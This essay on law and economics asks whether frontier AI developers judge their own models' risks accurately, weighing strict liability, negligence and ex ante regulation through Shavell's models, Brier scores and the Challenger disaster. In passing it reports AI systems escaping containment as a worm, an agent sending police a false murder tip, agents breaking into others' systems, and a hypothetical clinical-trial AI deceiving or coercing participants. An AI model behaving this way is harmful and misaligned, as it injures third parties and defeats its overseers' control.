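# Do AI developers judge the risks of their own models accurately? Private knowledge, commercial pressure and the law

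## The argument for leaving risk decisions to those who know most

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, know things about those models that almost nobody else does, because they have the test results, training records and logs of what the models did. A standard argument in law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives they create, is that if the party that creates a risk understands it better than the government does, the government should leave safety decisions to that party and make it pay for any harm. A related argument is that regulators and courts should rely on the companies' own assessments of their models. Both arguments depend on the assumption that those who know more judge better. But AI developers have a great deal of money at stake, and it is far from obvious that they judge the risks of their own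 models accurately.

### How liability and regulation reduce accidents

Ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs. An agency writes rules, requires tests or withholds approval until a company meets its conditions, and it can fine a company that ignores them even if nobody gets hurt. Under liability, which is governed by tort law, a court orders the party that caused a harm to compensate the victim afterwards. Companies that expect such orders have a financial reason to take care.

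Liability comes in two basic forms. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, Steven Shavell (2005) notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

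Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a case that shows the difference between strict liability and negligence. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm finds a weakness in the company's containment, escapes and damages millions of machines. Under strict liability, the company pays the machines' owners however good its containment was. Under negligence, the owners bear the loss themselves unless they show that the containment fell short of reasonable care.

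Suppose, as an illustration, that the worm would do $100 million of damage. With no containment, the chance of escape is 10 percent. Spending $2 million on containment cuts it to 4 percent, and spending $5 million cuts it to 3 percent. Adding the spending to the expected damage gives totals of $10 million, $6 million and $8 million, so spending $2 million is best for society. A company under strict liability pays for both containment and damage, so it chooses to spend $2 million. A company under negligence makes the same choice if the court sets the standard of care at that level, because a company that meets the standard doesn't have to pay for the damage.

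So the two rules can produce the same care, a result that Shavell's survey derives in general terms. But under strict liability, the court has to measure only the damage. Under negligence, it also has to know how much each level of containment costs and how much risk it removes, and then find out what the company did. The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. A company that meets the negligence standard spends $2 million on each such test and leaves $4 million of expected damage to other people, so it will run too many tests.

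### Why knowledge favours liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine when a society should rely on liability and when on regulation: differences in knowledge between the authority and private parties, the injurer's ability to pay, the chance that the injurer will be sued, and administrative costs.

Liability gives a firm too little reason to be careful when the firm can't pay for the harm it might cause. A firm with $100,000 in assets that causes $1 million of harm, for example, can pay only a tenth of it. Liability is also weaker when a firm may escape being sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Liability usually costs less to administer than the alternatives, because courts and lawyers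 cost money only after harm has happened, but lawsuits can cost more when pollution affects millions of people.

A regulator who writes a containment rule for AI companies has to know what containment costs and how well it works, both of which vary from company to company and from model to model. A regulator who gets them wrong will demand too much in some cases and too little in others. Under strict liability, nobody in government has to work out the right precaution, because each company weighs its own costs against the damages it expects to pay. This gives strict liability an advantage over both regulation and negligence where the injurer knows more than the state. In his survey, Shavell groups negligence with regulation among the methods that perform badly when the state's information is poor, because both require somebody in government to decide what the injurer should have done.

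In the 1984 article, Shavell found good reason to regulate activities with significant hazards to health or the environment directly, instead of leaving everything to liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a formal model in which it is generally better to use liability and regulation together.

### The argument in premises

Applied to AI, the case for liability has three premises:

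1. Developers hold more of the relevant facts about their models than regulators or courts do.
2. Whoever holds more of the facts estimates the risk more accurately.
3. A party that will have to pay for harm acts on its estimate.

It follows that liability puts the decision in the hands of the best judge.

Few people dispute the first premise, that developers know the most about their own models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes an "enormous asymmetry in technical expertise and knowledge" between frontier developers and basically everyone else, including academic experts in machine learning. The developer's informational advantage consists of the risk-relevant facts it has that a regulator or court lacks, but there are gaps in what developers know. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report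 that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026), one of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic seems to have found out only months later, while searching old logs, though an outsider would have had no logs to search.

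The third premise holds as long as the company expects a lawsuit and has the money to pay, so it depends on two of Shavell's other determinants. The second premise can fail because someone with good facts can still estimate a probability badly. People who use the argument seldom defend this premise, perhaps because it sounds like a truism.

### Weil and the critics

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes nearly this argument in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Weil accepts Anthropic's complaint that regulators are poorly placed to write rules that balance safety against innovation, and adds that frontier developers are "far better positioned" to do so, given their expertise and inside knowledge of their systems' capabilities and vulnerabilities. To make developers use that knowledge, Weil would have them pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they followed best practice. A negligence rule wouldn't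 achieve this. Suppose a company does all the standard testing before a release, and a user then gets around the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Weil expects developers to judge risks better because they know more, and premise 2 gets no separate support. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing on the legal site Lawfare, challenged this step. They see tort law as a useful supplement, but if forced to choose between it and administrative regulation they would "probably" choose regulation. Several of their reasons are also on Shavell's list, including that causation is hard to prove and that a catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth. They also argue that liability works through a company's own perception of risk, and they fear something like the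 winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to the bidder who most overrates the prize. The companies keenest to release models would be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally". They therefore call for precautions that bind every developer of sufficiently powerful models, whatever it thinks of its own risks.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that legislatures could make developers carry liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could then deploy a model only if it convinced an insurer to cover it or found investors willing to put up the capital instead. This policy, which Weil calls "a bit of a hybrid", may be a good one, but it rests on a different argument from the one for leaving risk decisions to those who know most. The insurer is involved because the developer's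 estimate might be wrong, and it has to form its own estimate with less information than the developer has.

Harms too large for any company to pay raise a similar problem. Weil proposes to deter them by awarding punitive damages in near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff would collect an extra $20 million. Strict liability was attractive because the court had only to measure the harm, but this scheme also requires it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil concedes the difficulty but points out that a regulator would face it too, and would have to make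 the estimate earlier, before a failure had revealed more about the system. The scheme also needs many near misses. Weil doubts that it would deter the worst risks if there were only ten near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three Lawfare writers, has since argued that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models, because their findings may help a plaintiff. If companies respond to that incentive, liability reduces the informational advantage that was supposed to justify it. Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to strict liability as the main tort rule for AI, and would let a plaintiff reach a jury just by showing that a model had plainly malfunctioned. But Ramakrishnan thinks no adjustment of the liability rules is likely to remove the incentive to stay ignorant. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan had suggested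 in the Wall Street Journal that command-and-control regulation might be premature, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but the 2026 article concludes that robust ex ante regulation is "urgently required".

### Proposals in 2026

For now, AI developers in the United States mostly face negligence law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. In the European Union, a directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to seek compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software.

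Pressure for stricter law grew over the summer and autumn of 2026, as AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that their work is an ultra-hazardous activity. Porcaro also wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultra-hazardous. By the start of October a bipartisan group of senators was pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Later that month Kahn reported in Fortune that strict liability was gaining support, but that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last two drawbacks have little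 to do with how well developers judge risk. A company that gives its model away can't control what others do with it, and one that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work itself.

People can support strict liability without accepting premise 2. In a one-page summary of its bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices. This argument is about who should bear the burden of proof, and it would stand even if developers were terrible judges of risk. People can also support liability without opposing regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Gary Marcus (2026) wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause and complains that some on the "technolibertarian right" use liability as an argument against regulating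 them.

### Relying on what developers report

The parallel argument is for deference, meaning that an authority adopts the developer's conclusion without forming its own from the evidence. It too has three premises:

1. Developers hold more of the relevant facts.
2. Whoever holds more of the facts estimates the risk more accurately.
3. Developers report their estimate faithfully.

An authority that wants the best available estimate should therefore take the developer's.

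In most cases, an authority would be deferring to a document that a company has written about its own model. A system card comes out with a model and describes its capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. A risk report explains how large the company thinks the dangers from its models are, and why. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All three mix facts that outsiders could not otherwise get with conclusions that outsiders might not share, and both are hard to check. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for others to verify their claims.

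The argument for liability does not depend on the honesty premise. A developer that privately thinks its model is dangerous but publicly calls it safe will still take care according to its private view, if it expects to pay damages. A regulator who defers to the developer has only the public view, and how far the regulator can rely on it depends on what the developer stands to gain from it, a question that has its own economic theory. Both liability and deference do depend on premise 2. If developers underestimate risk, those under strict liability will take too little care while sincerely believing it is enough, and regulators who defer to them will make the same mistake.

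Some legislation would combine the two arguments. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which covers harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers from liability if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer would have a good case for protection even if its report was badly mistaken, as long as it sincerely believed the report.

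## Holding the facts and judging the risk are different things

Premise 2, that whoever holds more of the facts estimates the risk more accurately, leaves out most of what a company does between testing a model and releasing it. The company gathers facts, estimates a probability, decides how much risk to accept and tells other people what it found. It can do any one of these badly even if it does the others well.

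### From evidence to report

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can operate other people's computers, and the actual probability that the release will cause serious harm is 20 percent. Testers attack the model's safeguards 200 times and get through 30 times. The safety team's evidence consists of these results and everything else it knows about the model. From this evidence, the team correctly estimates the probability of serious harm at 20 percent. The board's threshold, the highest risk it will accept, is 10 percent. The team reports its estimate to the board, and the board holds the model back.

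If the only thing that goes wrong is that the testers try attacks in English alone, they might get through just twice. An estimate of 2 percent could be reasonable on that evidence, and the board would release the model because the company lacked a fact it needed.

If the testers do get through 30 times, the team might still expect real attackers to be less skilled and engineers to patch the holes quickly, and settle on an estimate of 5 percent. The company then has all the facts, reports its estimate honestly and respects a sensible limit, but still releases a dangerous model.

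Or the team reports 20 percent, and the board raises its limit to 25 percent because a rival is about to launch. Nobody at the company has a false belief about the model. The people it might harm could well object to the new limit, but they would be disagreeing about how much risk to impose on others, and expertise in AI doesn't settle that.

The last possibility is that the team gets the estimate right and the board keeps its 10 percent limit, but the summary that reaches the board puts the risk at 5 percent. The board then approves a release it would have stopped if it had known the team's estimate.

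These failures need different remedies, though they look the same to an outsider, who each time sees a company with excellent information release a dangerous model. More testing helps when evidence is missing. Strict liability gives a company a reason to lower its threshold, but does much less to correct a sincere estimate that is too low. Premise 2 concerns only the step from evidence to estimate.

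### Calibration and resolution

Weather forecasters have studied what makes a probability estimate good, since they issue many and soon learn what happened. One criterion is calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts say, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that this isn't difficult to achieve if the forecasts needn't contain much information. Someone who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days in a town can forecast 30 percent every day and be well calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather.

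That person lacks resolution, the ability to tell riskier cases from safer ones, regardless of the probabilities assigned to them. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance of rain before dry days and 2 percent before wet ones has excellent resolution but terrible calibration.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both at once. For each forecast, take the stated probability and subtract it from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it didn't. Square the result, then average over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and higher scores are worse. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out how Allan Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973:

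Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate the calibration error, forecasts are grouped by the probability stated. The error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its cases in which the event happened, with larger groups counting for more. Resolution is the same kind of average, but of the squared gap between each group's share and the overall rate at which the events happened. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

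In a hypothetical set of 100 model releases, 50 carry a 2 percent chance of serious harm and 50 carry a 20 percent chance, so about 11 will end in serious harm. The developer, as an insider, can tell the two groups apart perfectly but sees every risk as a quarter of its real size. The ratio of perceived to true risk, here 0.25, is the optimism factor, k. The insider estimates the risk at 0.5 percent for the safer group and 5 percent for the riskier one. An outsider who can't tell the groups apart estimates it at 11 percent for every release.

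| | Safer 50 | Riskier 50 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.5% | 5% | 0.0114 | 0.0081 | 0.101 |
| Outsider | 11% | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Insider's figures times four | 2% | 20% | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.090 |

Base-rate uncertainty is 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.0979, in every row. The insider's stated figures miss the true ones by 0.015 and 0.15, for an average squared error of 0.0114. The true rates of the two groups each differ from the overall rate by 0.09, so resolution is 0.09², or 0.0081. The insider's extra knowledge therefore improves the score by about 0.008, but optimism worsens it by about 0.011, which leaves the insider less accurate than someone who knows only the overall rate.

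The insider and the outsider differ more in their decisions than in their scores. With a risk limit of 10 percent, the insider releases all 100 models, and about 11 of them do serious harm. The outsider releases none, which prevents that harm but also holds back 50 fairly safe models. Multiplying the insider's estimates by four would block only the 50 riskier models, and one of the 50 released would be expected to do serious harm.

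If the insider were less optimistic, with the same k above about 0.37 for every release, the insider would score better than the outsider. But the insider's estimate for the riskier group exceeds the 10 percent limit only if k is above 0.5, so an insider with a k of 0.4 would be more accurate than the outsider and still release everything.

The example also favors the outsider by assuming they know the true overall rate. Nobody has a record of 100 comparable frontier models and which of them led to catastrophes. An outsider who guessed 5 percent or 17 percent for every release would score slightly worse than the insider. The arithmetic shows only that better facts don't guarantee a better estimate, not how often real developers do worse than outsiders.

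### Biases that an authority can and can't correct

Multiplying by four works because the insider's optimism is the same for every release and somebody knows how large it is. Zhu and Ebert explain that, in principle, statistical correction can always fix calibration but can't improve resolution. A biased expert is therefore much more useful than an ignorant one, if the bias is stable and there is a record to measure it by. Here the insider's figures imply about three serious harms in 100 releases, so after seeing 11 harms, a regulator would have a fair idea of what to multiply by.

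Now suppose the bias depends on what the company stands to gain. The developer judges most releases correctly, but estimates the risk of its flagship products, which make up 25 of the 50 riskier releases, at a tenth of the true level. It says 2 percent for the 50 safer models and the 25 flagships, and 20 percent for the other 25 riskier models. A regulator with a complete record would find that serious harm followed about 8 percent of the releases rated at 2 percent. But raising the estimate for those releases to 8 percent still leaves them all under the 10 percent limit, so the 25 flagships go out, each with a 20 percent chance of serious harm. If the regulator instead multiplied the 2 percent estimates by ten, it would stop the 50 safer models along with the flagships.

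The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the stated figures alone, because the developer has given the same number to two very different risks. It would also have to know which releases mattered most to the company and how much the company's optimism grew with the stakes. The regulator could instead form its own estimate from the evidence, but then it wouldn't be relying on the developer's judgment.

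### The Challenger estimates

People inside one organisation can differ enormously about a single risk. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

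Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, wrote that it couldn't be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, then put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000.

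The engineers didn't always agree. For the same engines, the appendix gives an estimate of 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall, the customer, and 1 in 10,000 from engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built them. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers were therefore far more optimistic than Marshall's, although they presumably knew the engines at least as well as anyone.

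The shuttle's later history favours the higher estimates. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, it flew 133 successful missions and had two fatal failures, or about one loss in 68 flights. NASA changed the design after Challenger, so this isn't a clean test of the earlier figures, but if the risk were 1 in 100,000, even one loss in 135 flights would be very surprising. Brier scores barely separate the estimates, because someone who said 1 in 100 before every flight would have scored 0.0146 and someone who said 1 in 100,000 would have scored 0.0148. For very rare disasters, the expected number of losses is a more informative comparison. Over 135 flights, it is 1.35 for the first estimate and 0.00135 for the second.

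Even that comparison would have been of little use before Challenger. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, the chance of that happening is 79 percent. Nobody could have detected the managers' bias by counting lost shuttles.

It isn't even clear that the managers' figure was an estimate. Feynman quoted a NASA safety document's claim that, because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If it meant the second, somebody had written down a threshold instead of an estimate. He also thought that managers might have exaggerated the figure to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or might have sincerely believed it.

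### Did the managers have the same facts?

If NASA's managers didn't know what the engineers knew, we can learn little from Challenger about how well-informed people judge risk. Some evidence suggests they didn't. Feynman told Lovingood that engineers and managers seemed to differ in their "information and knowledge". In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know the recent history of the O-ring problems, or that Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had at first advised against launching. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead had they known everything, so the failure at the top was largely one of reporting.

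But managers one level down did hear the engineers' case. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers went through their charts with managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in a long conference call. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and no shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly, and Thiokol recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour, and a senior vice president asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection, and Thiokol recommended launching.

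Lund's reversal is about as close as the case comes to a controlled comparison, because he reached opposite conclusions on nearly the same evidence within an hour or so. The main new point was that a ring with a large piece cut out of it had still sealed in earlier tests. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that on this evening he felt he had to prove the booster wouldn't work, and that he couldn't. He may have thought the launch just as dangerous as before, but stopping it clearly now took more proof of danger, so the threshold had changed.

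When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who kept objecting, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had inspected the damage from the coldest flight himself and could say that a colder launch was worse. He had some resolution but no calibrated number, and the people who wanted to launch took the missing number as a weakness in his case.

They could have found stronger evidence in the flight records. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of the Presidential Commission's report, the managers looked at the temperatures of only those flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and saw no pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven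 with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The dividing line is easier to pick in hindsight, but the commission concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the connection. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. Both had the relevant facts, but nobody, including the engineers, had used them to estimate the risk.

The same chapter suggests that NASA headquarters had less of an excuse, because it received a detailed briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985. The briefers concluded that it was safe to keep flying, but the commission thought the history of damage they presented was enough to require a fix before the next flight.

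The booster statistics are the best evidence that people can have the facts and still misjudge the risk. Jones recounts that NASA needed a figure for the risk of launching a spacecraft that carried plutonium, and the first study found that solid rocket boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA then made what it called an engineering judgment and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently because the sponsor wanted it to. An internal analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center put the figure at 1 in 100,000. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid rocket flights. There may have been good reasons to expect the shuttle's boosters to do better than older ones, and Feynman accepted that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he thought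 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

Multiplying the managers' figure by 1,000 would have given 1 in 100, close to the shuttle's eventual record. But the result would have been the same for a launch at 75°F as for the one at 26°F that the engineers were trying to stop.

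## How much underestimation cancels the advantage of liability

Companies that underestimate their risks take too little care under strict liability, but a regulator who knows less than they do may have to apply one rule to all of them, however much they differ. With one addition, the model in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) can show how much companies must underestimate their risks before the single rule does less damage than liability.

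### Shavell's model

Each party in the model does something risky and chooses a level of care, x, measured in dollars. Spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, though each dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which varies between parties, and each party knows its own h. The social goal is to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so parties that could do more harm should spend more.

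The regulator knows how h varies across the population but not the h of any one party, so it has to set one standard for everybody. Its best standard is the level of care that would suit a party of average harm. Safer parties then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little.

Liability lets each party act on its own level of harm, h, but a party with assets y can't pay more than y, and victims sue only with probability q. The party therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and assets always cover the harm, the party minimises the same total as society would, and liability alone gives the ideal result. Otherwise, parties take too little care.

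Shavell shows that regulation works better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if parties are so alike that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise, liability works better. Using both is often better than using either alone. The threat of damages makes the most dangerous parties spend more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safest parties some needless expense. Liability adds nothing if it is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard.

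In Shavell's numerical example, the probability of an accident is e^(−0.1x), where x is dollars spent on care, so every $7 or so of care halves it. Harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care, the right amount for a party that could do $55,000 of harm. If parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of suit, liability does better than this standard, and the best policy combines liability with a standard of only $70. If they have $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance, the standard does better, and adding liability doesn't help. In an intermediate case, with assets of $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of suit, Shavell ranks liability first, but recomputing the figures gives almost a tie, with the standard about five cents cheaper per party.

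Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that the case for combining liability with regulation depends on courts repeatedly letting some injurers off. If courts raised damages to make up for the missing lawsuits, and all injurers were equally wealthy, using both instruments would never work better than using the better one alone. Joint use can help when wealth varies, because a safety standard can control injurers who are too poor to fear a lawsuit while liability controls the rich.

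### Injurers who lack a fact

Shavell then extends the model to parties who don't know everything about their own risks. Harm now has two components. Each party knows the first, which lies between $0 and $90,000. Only the regulator knows the second, which is the same for everybody and equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Parties know those odds, so they behave roughly as if the second component were $10,000.

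Suppose again that assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90 percent. If the hidden component really is $10,000, the best standard to combine with liability is $70, as before. If it is $20,000, parties underestimate the harm they could do, and the best standard rises to $81. If it is zero, they overestimate the harm and take more than enough care under liability alone, so a standard is unnecessary.

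Liability alone still beats regulation alone at all three values. One reason is that every party underestimates its potential harm by the same dollar amount. When the hidden component is $20,000, the safest party underestimates the harm it could do by half, but the most dangerous party underestimates it by only about 9 percent.

These injurers underestimate risk because they lack a fact. They would correct themselves if the regulator told them, so Shavell has to assume that the information is too complex or technical to pass on. They are also right on average over the three possibilities. An optimistic AI developer may already have the fact but give it too little weight. *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, 1998) makes this distinction about ordinary people, who may know the statistics on smoking reasonably well and still misjudge the danger to themselves.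 It describes the problem as an inability "to process accurately the information one possesses", and more statistics may not help such a person much.

### Adding an optimism factor

The following calculation uses the numbers from Shavell's basic example but is not in his paper. Suppose that each injurer knows its h but believes the probability of an accident is k × p(x), where k is the optimism factor. To isolate the effect of optimism, suppose also that victims always sue and injurers can always pay.

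The ideal spending on care is 10 × ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to $69 for the safest party and $92 for the most dangerous. It reduces the probability of an accident to 10/h, which leaves $10 of expected harm in every case. An optimist spends as though the harm were only k × h. That saves 10 × ln(1/k) on care, but raises expected harm from $10 to $10/k. The net loss to society is therefore:

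Loss from optimism = 10 × (1/k − 1 − ln(1/k))

| Optimism factor (k) | Saved on care | Expected harm | Net loss per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $1.05 | $11.11 | $0.06 |
| 0.6 | $5.11 | $16.67 | $1.56 |
| 0.5 | $6.93 | $20.00 | $3.07 |
| 0.25 | $13.86 | $40.00 | $16.14 |
| 0.1 | $23.03 | $100.00 | $66.97 |

The uniform standard of $86.12 costs society about $1.50 per party more than the ideal, because it doesn't account for differences between parties. Liability and the standard therefore break even near k = 0.6. Liability still does better if injurers see a 1 percent risk as 0.7 percent, but the standard does better if they see it as 0.5 percent, even though the regulator can't tell a party that could do $10,000 of harm from one that could do $100,000.

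Underestimating the risk slightly causes little loss, but the loss grows quickly as the underestimate gets larger. At k = 0.25, it is more than ten times the loss from the uniform standard. If the true risk of losing a space shuttle was 1 in 100, the NASA managers who put it at 1 in 100,000 had a k of 0.001. In this example, an error that large would cost about $9,900 per party.

Optimism has the same effect on care as a lower chance of being sued, because k and q both multiply the damages that a party expects to pay. Shavell's results carry over with k × q in place of q. If parties are certain to be sued and can pay in full, using liability and a standard together is best for any k between 0.55 and 1. At k = 0.6, the best joint standard is about $80. Parties that could do more than $50,000 of harm take more care than it requires, and society saves roughly 20 cents per party compared with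 the best standard alone. At 0.55 or below, even the most dangerous party would choose to spend no more than $86.12, so the threat of damages changes nobody's behaviour. Victims would still be better off with a right to compensation, but the model includes only the cost of care and the total harm, not who bears it.

### What moves the break-even

The break-even doesn't depend on how large the harms are. If every party could do a thousand times as much harm, and could pay for it, both losses would stay the same in dollars. The break-even also doesn't depend on how well care works, since doubling the effect of each dollar spent on it would halve both losses. This result assumes that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and real precautions may not work that way.

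The break-even point depends mostly on how much injurers differ in the harm they could do. If harm ranged only from $50,000 to $60,000, a uniform standard would cost a cent or two more than the ideal, and it would beat liability once injurers saw less than about 95% of the true risk. If instead nine parties in ten could do $10,000 of harm and the tenth could do $1 million, the best uniform standard would be about $93, far too much for the nine and far too little for the tenth. It would cost about $19 per party more than the ideal. The break-even point would then fall to about 23%, so liability would still do slightly better than the standard when injurers saw only a quarter of the true risk.

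It isn't obvious which population AI developers resemble. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they use similar methods, so a single rule might suit them fairly well. But the harm a model can do also depends on where it runs. A model that summarises documents inside one company's network is much less dangerous than the same model with access to thousands of customers' bank accounts.

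A regulator can reduce the problem by sorting cases into groups. In Shavell's example, setting one standard for parties that could do up to $55,000 of harm and another for the rest cuts the loss from about $1.50 to less than 60 cents and raises the break-even point to roughly 0.73. Van der Merwe and colleagues propose a simple version of this, with rules only for sufficiently powerful models. The regulator has to know enough to put each model in the right group, but it doesn't have to know the exact risk.

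Weak liability also raises the break-even. It is about 0.7 when assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90 percent, as in Shavell's mildest case. Underestimation and weak liability may well occur together in AI. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that overconfidence is prevalent in the frontier AI industry because the industry is young and has many venture-backed startups. Such startups can also be too small to pay for a catastrophe. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund the research, concludes that the government should require a form of insurance.

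An industry's average optimism can be misleading because the loss from optimism grows faster than optimism itself. If half the injurers see the whole risk and half see a quarter of it, the average k is 0.625, just above the break-even. But the average loss is about $8, nearly all of it from the more optimistic half, compared with $1.30 if every injurer had a k of 0.625. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* similarly finds that regulation does better than liability if the chance of being sued varies enough between parties and harm doesn't vary too much.

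The choice between liability and regulation also depends on who is optimistic about the risk. In *Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks*, Miceli, Rabon and Segerson (2012) generally prefer liability when buyers misjudge a product's danger. Optimism among injurers favours regulation, at least if the regulator doesn't share it.

Some of Shavell's assumptions favor regulation. His regulator knows exactly how much each dollar of care reduces the risk, and is uncertain only about how much harm each party could cause. An AI regulator might not know whether a given containment measure works at all. The cost of care could also vary between companies, which would make a uniform standard worse.

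The model makes other assumptions that favor liability, including that courts always measure harm correctly. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or developing something new. It proposes safety standards based on what the state can learn in advance, and in some situations it would exempt companies that comply from liability altogether. This exemption would remove the main benefit of using regulation and liability together in Shavell's model, where the most dangerous parties do more than the standard requires only because they remain liable. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed has the same drawback, and it offers protection from liability in return for published reports instead of a particular level of care.

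### Regulators misjudge risk too

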